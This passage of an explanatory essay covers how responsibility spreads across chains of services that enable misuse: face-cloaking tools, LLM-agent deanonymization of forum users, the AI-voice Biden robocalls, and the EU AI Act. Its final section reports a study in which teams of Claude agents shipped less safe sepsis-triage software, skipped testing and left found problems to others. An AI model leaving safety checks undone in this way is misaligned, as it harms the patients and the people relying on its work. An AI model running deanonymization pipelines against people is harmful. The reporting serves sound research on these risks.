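Independent evidence on the brokers is less encouraging. In August, Stanford (2026) described research by two of its institutes that found only 9% of data brokers fully complied with California's privacy law. This is compatible with the 99% figure, which counts a user as a success if just one broker complies. The study also provides little evidence of how brokers have behaved since deletions began. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test whether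 brokers comply. Mandatory independent audits do not start until January 2028, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*.

Tobin suggests that anyone can check by searching for their own name and searching again a few months later. Auditors could run a similar check on a larger scale by comparing a sample of supposedly deleted records with what the broker still holds.

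DROP's design is still much better than separate forms. A stalker who finds no entry in one directory can try the next, so removing entries from all of them at once prevents much more than removing them one by one. The directories also don't have to guess why someone is searching, because they only need to know that the person listed wants to be removed. Someone looking for a lost cousin will sometimes be disappointed because the cousin chose to be removed.

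### Altering a photograph before posting it

People can also try to make their pictures useless to a face search engine. Researchers have built programs that change a photograph so that it looks almost the same to a person but produces a very different faceprint. If an engine later copies the picture, a search for that face should not find it.

Protego, by Wang and colleagues, learns a pattern from several dozen photographs of one person, then bends the pattern to fit the angle and expression of the face in each new photograph. No colour value changes by more than about 6% of its range. The researchers tested it on 20 celebrities in a database of about 41,000 pictures, counting how many of each celebrity's pictures a search found.

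Without protection, the face recognition model in the main test found 72% of them. It found about 1% when only the search picture or only the stored pictures had the pattern, and 18% when both did. Earlier programs did badly in the last case because they changed all of a person's pictures in a similar way, so the altered pictures still matched one another. Protego is designed to make them match less. A version without this feature let the model find 79%, which is worse than no protection.

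The 1% result is the relevant one for I-XRAY because someone wearing smart glasses takes a new picture, without the pattern. Wang and colleagues call that result unrealistic because a searcher may instead use a picture from the web that already has the pattern. The 1% result also applies only if every stored picture of the person has the pattern. A single unaltered photograph, perhaps one that a friend or employer posted years ago, is as easy to find as before.

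FaceCloak, described in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), needs less preparation. It generates eight artificial pictures of a person from one photograph and uses them to compute a pattern that the person can add to any later photograph. The researchers tested it on two collections of 500 people each, mixed with more than 10,000 pictures of others. An altered picture counted as protected if none of the five closest matches showed the same person. Averaged over six recognition models, 79% to 83% of altered pictures were protected in one collection and about 75% in the other, which consisted of celebrities.

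Those rates are for one picture, and most people have several online. If each of ten altered pictures had an 80% chance of escaping a search, and the failures were independent, all ten would escape only 11% of the time. The failures would probably be related, so the chance might be higher. Still, a single match on a page with a name is enough to identify someone through an engine like PimEyes.

The figures for the two programs can't be compared directly. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 100 papers on hiding identity in pictures of faces and counts more than 60 datasets and 20 measures of success. It also warns against testing on a single recognition model, because a change that fools one may not fool another. Both programs did well on models they had not trained against, but neither test included PimEyes or Clearview.

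The more serious problem is that protection can become outdated. Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2021 that people who alter their pictures have to commit to a method when they post them, while a search engine's operator can keep the pictures until a better model is available. They showed that newer models could recognise faces that older protection programs had disguised. An operator could also train a model to recognise faces disguised by a particular program. Wang and colleagues admit that training on protected pictures may weaken Protego, but consider it impractical because someone would have to label the pictures by hand. That seems too optimistic, because Protego's code is public and an operator could add the pattern to photographs of people it has already identified.

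No program can change pictures that an engine has already copied. Yahn and colleagues say that FaceCloak is "not a catch-all solution". It may be most useful to someone with few pictures online, such as a teenager whose parents have posted unusually few.

### Names behind anonymous accounts

Someone who posts under an invented name, with no photograph, may still be identifiable. Their posts can reveal a profession, a city, a former employer and a taste in films, and few people share the same combination. Investigators have long been able to identify people this way, but it took them hours, and language models now let people do it with far less time and effort.

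*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the names and links, had a model summarise each person's posts, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

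The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent gave a name for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and nine of the names seemed right. The researchers had no list of true identities, so they had to judge this themselves.

For larger searches, the researchers built a pipeline that started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model extracted personal details from each user's posts, and software converted these details into numbers to quickly find the 100 most similar users. Other models then chose the best match and estimated how likely it was to be right. When the pipeline answered only if that estimate was very high, it found 45% of the people, and 99% of its answers were right. An older method without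 language models found 0.1%.

These rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't being careful. In a harder test, which matched Reddit users across two sets of posts only by the films they discussed, the pipeline found just 2.8% at the same level of accuracy. People who discussed more films were much easier to find. When the researchers accepted one wrong answer in ten, the pipeline found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

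A real searcher also doesn't know whether the person is in the database at all. Lermen and colleagues account for this with a formula for precision, the share of the system's answers that are right:

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Here *π* is the share of people who have a match, *T* is how often the system finds it, and *W* is how often it names someone else instead. *F* is how often it names somebody when there is no match. If only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find an estimated 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

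With those numbers, *F* could be at most about one in a million. The test included only about 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. Lermen and colleagues present the result as a conjecture, and it should stay one until someone runs a much larger test. The results for people who do have a match are better supported.

As a defence, Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast software can request user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. These measures would obstruct the large pipeline, which needs every candidate's posts before it can compare them. They would do much less against the agent, which reads a few pages about one person, as I-XRAY did. The researchers are also pessimistic about refusals by the language model, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

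### Who else is kept out

Bulk limits make some research harder. Lermen and colleagues needed thousands of people's posts to show how exposed those people were, so the limits they recommend would make a study like theirs harder to repeat. X ended free access to its API for researchers in 2023, and many projects on disinformation had to stop or pay. Approved access partly solves this problem. European law now lets researchers apply for data from the largest platforms, much as Microsoft makes customers apply for face recognition, but a journalist or student without a university's backing would find it harder to get access this way.

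Archives can lose access to websites that want to keep their data from AI companies, because those companies can use the archived copies instead. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, since AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Reddit's concern was reasonable, but its decision means that future historians will have much less of Reddit to read.

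Most sites can't block every bot because they need search engines. A shop or newspaper that blocked them would lose many of its visitors, and Kim and colleagues' university exempted them from its own experiment. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* describes an addition to robots.txt, proposed by Cloudflare, that lets owners state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. An owner can then allow search engines and still object to AI training, though bots can ignore these preferences too.

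Blocking has benefits besides privacy. Kim and colleagues cite reports of websites that went offline because AI scrapers requested thousands of downloads, so keeping some bots out can keep a site open for its readers. But if websites had a strong legal right to block anyone who reads their pages with software, data brokers could use it against the next journalists who check whether brokers hide their deletion pages.

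## Who should act when no layer can judge?

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. As with I-XRAY, someone had combined ordinary services to make the calls. This time, though, investigators obtained the emails and call records, so there is good evidence of what information each company had.

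### From a script to 9,581 calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, later fined him. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he emailed a script on a Saturday morning to a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician, who was paid $150, made the recording with ElevenLabs and sent back two versions 76 minutes later.

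Kramer also hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. He gave it the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a number to display as the caller ID. That number, which Kramer had found in a public campaign finance record, belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. On Sunday evening Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a sister company, Life, which passed them to telephone companies. One of these, Lingo Telecom, put 3,978 of the calls onto the public network.

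| Company | What it had | A check it could have made | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | The script and the imitated voice | Ask for proof of the speaker's consent | Banned the account after the calls |
| Voice Broadcasting | The recording, the voter list and the number to display | Listen to the message and ask whose number it was | Placed the calls |
| Lingo | The calls and the displayed number | Check the caller's right to use the number | Marked the calls as fully trustworthy |
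| Voters' phone companies | The displayed number and Lingo's mark | Block or label suspicious calls | Connected calls to thousands of voters |

Unlike any company in the I-XRAY chain, Voice Broadcasting had all the pieces. With Kramer's permission, it even added a sentence to the end of the message telling listeners which number to call to stop further calls. Kramer said afterwards that the company knew nothing of his plan, but anyone there who played the recording would have heard what sounded like the president discouraging his own party's voters from voting.

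The first person to notice something wrong was the owner of the number shown on caller ID, who was outside the chain. At 6:17 that evening, the owner got a call from a man returning a "political call", and ten more calls followed by about eight o'clock. The owner spent that night and the next day correcting the message for as many voters as possible, and reported it to the state's attorney general on Monday morning. The White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake, so some voters heard the correction in time. Biden won as a write-in candidate, but his win doesn't show how many people stayed home.

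### A trust mark from a tick-box form

American telephone companies already had a defence against false caller numbers, a system called STIR/SHAKEN that most have had to use since June 2021. The first company to carry a call attaches a digitally signed statement about the caller. The last company verifies the signature and can use the statement, along with other information, to decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

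The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), its case against Lingo, describes three grades. An A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that link. A C means it has no relationship with whoever started the call, as often happens with calls from abroad.

Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A grade based on a one-page form from 2021. On the form, Life had ticked a box promising to identify its own customers and verify their numbers, so nobody had to break the cryptography. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had applied the grade by mistake, and later that it had verified the number through its contract with Life.

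B would have been a more accurate grade, because Lingo knew Life but had not checked the number. The FCC argued that the false A made the calls less likely to be blocked or flagged. That is plausible, but a B might not have stopped the calls, and Lingo carried only 42% of them. An FCC commissioner wrote that "it is the combination of these events" that can do the most damage.

The system also checks only the number. A fraudster who rents a number in their own name and plays a cloned voice can properly receive an A. The grade then helps investigators find the caller, but the person answering can't use it to determine whose voice they are hearing.

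### Fined, acquitted and unpaid

On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) confirmed that an existing law on "artificial or prerecorded" voices covers AI voices. The law generally requires consent before someone plays such a voice to a mobile phone. As JD Supra points out, the ruling doesn't ban every AI voice in a robocall, although the FCC's headline announced that it had made them illegal.

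The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, which prohibits displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was serious. If Kramer had displayed his own number, this law would not have applied, however convincing the voice.

In the criminal case, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He admitted organising the calls but testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not approved the primary's date, which made the vote a meaningless straw poll. The verdict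 doesn't show which argument persuaded the jurors.

In a separate lawsuit, a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reported in November 2025 that he was refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC. The FCC may find it hard to collect, because it would need to persuade a jury and one jury has already sided with Kramer. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to issue fines without a jury, but only because nobody has to pay until the government has proved its case afresh to one (Mayer Brown, 2026).

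Lingo settled by agreeing to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed. According to Mintz (2024), it must also verify each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and can give an A only to calls from numbers it issued itself. In a statement quoted by Commsrisk, Lingo maintained that it had broken no rules. Voice Broadcasting and Life settled the voters' lawsuit by accepting a court judgment in May 2025 (the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*).

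The person most to blame had paid nothing by late 2025, while a company that had only been careless agreed to pay and to change how it works. This is only one case, but the facts were unusually favourable to the authorities, who had a confession and a trail of emails.

### Defences where the output lands

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse where the output arrives, such as in email scanners. Telephone companies, banks and social media platforms could provide similar defences against other kinds of misuse.

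The robocall supports this view in one respect. A human impressionist could have replaced ElevenLabs, but Kramer could not have reached thousands of voters in an evening without telephone companies. Those companies depend on each other. On February 6 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls, and told every other American provider that it could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not fix the problem within 48 hours. Lingo replied the next day. Few companies in the face search chain are under a threat like that. But the defence that should have worked on the night of the calls had failed because of a form, and the FCC's order came two weeks after the vote.

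There is little evidence that caller authentication has reduced fraud overall. Americans' reported losses to imposter scams rose from $2.3 billion in 2021, the year the system became compulsory, to $3.5 billion in 2025. Not all of these scams involve phone calls, and losses might have grown faster without the system, so the rise doesn't show that the system failed. But the figures give no sign of a large success either.

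When a scammer clones a grandchild's voice, the bank can see an eighty-year-old customer sending $5,000 to an account they have never paid before, even though it doesn't hear the call. In 2020, large British banks began checking whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the account. Their trade body, UK Finance, put losses from customers tricked into making a transfer at about £456 million in 2019 and £451 million in 2024. People made many more online payments by 2024, so the check may have prevented some losses, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

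These defences also require telephone companies to add equipment and staff to check customers, which is hardest on small companies. Honest callers can suffer too, as when a patient ignores a clinic's reminder because it was labelled spam. In October 2024 Britain began making banks reimburse most victims of these transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives both banks a reason to look for fraud, but also to delay unusual payments, including legitimate ones such as a deposit on a house.

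The approach does less to protect the people whom I-XRAY identified. A phone call passes through a network and a stolen payment passes through a bank, but the students' software sent an address to the wearer's phone. A stalker could then go to the victim's home without using another service that could intervene. A platform could remove the address if the stalker posted it, but a stalker has little reason to post it.

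### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

If several companies could help prevent a harm but none can reliably recognise it, lawmakers and courts still have to decide who must try. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made an influential proposal in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider. Under this rule, a factory that could have prevented injuries by fitting a $100 guard to a machine should pay for those injuries, even if very careful workers would have kept their hands clear.

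The principle is about cost, so it can put a duty on a party that did nothing morally wrong, and it doesn't require that party to judge every case correctly. Calabresi later argued, with Jon Hirschoff, that the law should look for whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison.

For a safeguard against misuse, a reasonable measure is

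cost per harm prevented = (cost of running the safeguard + value of the legitimate use lost) / number of harms prevented.

Suppose a language model's host could refuse to identify people from web pages at a cost of $1 million a year. Most of the stalkers it refused would switch to another model, so the refusals would prevent 20 cases of stalking, at $50,000 each. Suppose also that a face search site could check that customers upload only their own faces, which would cost $4 million a year but prevent 400 cases, at $10,000 each. As this invented example shows, the company with the cheapest safeguard isn't always the least-cost avoider.

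In the real chain, the face search site, PimEyes, is probably the best candidate to act. It could check whose face each customer uploads, and few others have an index as large. Any assessment of this check should count the lost searches of people investigating a suspicious dating profile, but arguably not the lost income from searches that PimEyes's own terms prohibit, because the company already says it doesn't want those customers.

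People directories are a close second to face search, since they supply the home address and can delete an entry without knowing why anyone wants it. Both can act, because a stalker who gets a name from a face search may know enough to find the person at work without a directory, and one who already knows the name doesn't need the face search.

A live check at the site would protect people in the pictures who have never heard of the site. A defender of these companies could reply that it would take less effort for those people to protect themselves by opting out. One opt-out takes little effort, but if each took ten minutes, 250 million American adults would need about 42 million hours to leave a single site.

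The stalker could avoid the harm at no cost by not stalking anyone, and criminal law already requires this. The least-cost principle is useful for deciding what else to do about people who break that law or whom the police never find.

In the robocall, the least-cost avoider was arguably Voice Broadcasting. It had already opened the recording to add a sentence, and could have listened to the rest in about a minute. Lingo would have had to ask Life about a number, which would also have taken little effort but would have revealed less. The FCC fined only Kramer and Lingo. Its rules on grading calls gave it an obvious case against Lingo, which may explain the choice better than any comparison of the effort each company would have needed.

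The principle has a serious weakness when no one can enforce a duty against the cheapest avoider, which can then ignore it. PimEyes may be an example, since Hamburg's data protection authority saw no way to enforce a decision against it. The next candidate might be a payment company that handles PimEyes subscriptions, but it can't refuse individual searches. It would have to cut off every customer, including those looking for their own photographs.

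### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or a general-purpose model (roughly what others call a foundation model), and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for its work. Someone who uses a system for purely personal reasons has no duties as a deployer, so these duties don't apply to most stalkers.

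The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. If the model is among the most powerful, the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks. The provider of a finished system is responsible for how that system works, with much stricter duties if the Act classes it as high-risk. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions, monitor the system and put competent people in charge of it. The law firm Cobalt describes maintaining the documentation between these three parties as an ongoing obligation. Better documentation would help a company that wants to use a model safely, but the model's developer would not have learned from it that two students were connecting the model to a face search engine.

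The Act also relies on a ban for face search. It prohibits using AI to build or enlarge a face recognition database by "untargeted scraping" of people's pictures from the internet or security cameras (quoted in Inside Global Tech, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban is consistent with earlier decisions in which European authorities fined Clearview under privacy law.

The ban is aimed at the part of the chain that is hardest to replace, and it requires no judgement about individual searches. But its wording covers building the database, so a customer who searches an existing one doesn't seem to break the ban. Copying a few pages about one person, as I-XRAY did, would probably count as targeted. The ban may also be as hard to enforce as the Clearview fines.

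The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law, changed several dates in the AI Act. The law firms White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and VdA give the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Who has the duty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on untargeted scraping of faces | Providers and deployers | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models | Model providers | Yes, since August 2025 for new models |
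| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated output | System providers | Yes, since December 2 for older systems too |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent | Providers and deployers, on different conditions | Yes, since December 2 |
| Main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | No, from December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk systems built into products | Providers and deployers | No, from August 2028 |

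The delay matters because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists remote biometric identification, which may include face search, as a high-risk use. A face search company could therefore be breaking the scraping ban today, a year before its duties to manage risks and keep records begin.

The AI Act's new ban on intimate images divides responsibility in a way that would suit other chains. Jarovsky (2026) quotes the conditions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. A provider breaks it if the system is intended to make them, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards, including a way to correct reported misuse.

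Each party is therefore responsible for what it can know. The user knows the purpose, while the provider knows what its system can do and what people keep doing with it. The provider doesn't have to recognise every bad request, but it can't avoid responsibility by saying that users agreed to its terms. This rule would make it much harder for PimEyes, a face search engine, to rely on a ban without checking whether users follow it.

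The provider is responsible for a foreseeable outcome only if users can reach it "without requiring significant technical modification", a condition that is likely to cause arguments. Retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals is a modification, but a court will have to decide whether such an easy one is significant.

### Punish the misuser or regulate the maker?

In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, an article from the American think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Ambrose (2026) argues against new rules of this kind for smart glasses. All fifty states already have laws on recording conversations. New York's courts ban visitors from wearing smart glasses inside courtrooms, but they also ban filming there with a phone. Ambrose points out that people once had similar fears about phone cameras, and about cameras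 before that. Someone can livestream from a phone all day without a warning light.

This approach lets honest users, such as a traveller who wants a translation or a blind person who wants to avoid hazards, buy the same glasses as before. Lawmakers don't have to predict which devices will become popular. A law about behaviour also still applies if a stalker switches from glasses to a phone, whereas the recording-light bills in California and Pennsylvania concern the device.

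However, Ambrose supports a new, comprehensive federal privacy law and suggests that lawmakers could act against accessories that defeat the recording light, comparing them to radar jammers and to licence plate covers that fool toll cameras. This would be a well-chosen duty on sellers, because few people have a good reason to buy a cover that hides the light but not the lens.

The robocall shows the strengths and limits of relying on existing law. The FCC extended an old statute to AI voices within weeks and fined Kramer under another, but getting him to pay was difficult. With face search, the problem comes earlier, because many of the steps may be lawful. Laws on recording conversations don't cover a silent photograph on a train platform, and people directories are meant for looking up names. The police may have nothing to charge until the stalking starts, when the stalker already has the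 address.

Duties on makers can take effect earlier, and a regulator has far fewer makers than users to watch. But these duties also burden everyone who uses the product properly, and a large company can bear that burden more easily than a small one. The case for them is strongest where a maker can foresee the misuse, honest users would lose little, and substitutes are scarce. A face search site fits that description fairly well, but a camera and a language model fit it badly, and ITIF's approach seems better for those.

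### Nine agents and one safety lead

Another objection to sharing duties among many companies is that each may leave the work to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this problem among AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

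In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal here if missed. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each averages $1,445 per patient.

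Teams chose less safe software than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave on another.

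Srinivasan and colleagues then had a language model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. Each agent kept to its own part of the program. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from 1960s psychology experiments in which people were slower to help someone in trouble if they thought that others could hear too.

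The table shows how much several arrangements improved on the ordinary team in the sepsis task. The last column gives an estimate of how much of that improvement came from more testing, discovering and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Explained by checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
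| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer the manager put in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. The safety document was a set of requirements the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts without making them check the whole system. A lead alone worked better with some models than with others, and using both was the most reliable.

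Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't close the gap in the sepsis task either. This suggests that making all the companies in a chain responsible in the same general terms may not work.

The explanation is less certain than the gap. Checking and fixing accounted for much less of the difference in the news task, and the percentages come from a statistical analysis, not from an experiment that changed only those behaviours. A higher safety score isn't always better, because software that treated every patient would score 100% and waste a lot of money. All the agents were Claude models and were cooperating.

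The agents shared a goal and a folder, so any of them could have looked at the whole program, but PimEyes and FastPeopleSearch are separate businesses that can't see each other's records. The companies may also profit from the misuse, while the agents gained nothing from missing a patient. So a company that passes responsibility along can be doing it deliberately.

The finding probably applies best to a single firm, or to a firm and its contracted suppliers. The case of Lingo's form closely resembles the transcripts, where agents noticed a problem and left it to someone else. Lingo left Life to check the numbers, and Life had its own customer to rely on. A Lingo employee who was responsible for dealing with false numbers and could stop a customer's calls might have asked how much the ticked box proved.

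Meta could appoint someone like this for its glasses, because it controls the camera, the app and any face recognition software it adds. With I-XRAY, only the two students who built it could change every step of the pipeline, so nobody else could have done the job. A safety lead at PimEyes, for example, could not have deleted an address from FastPeopleSearch.
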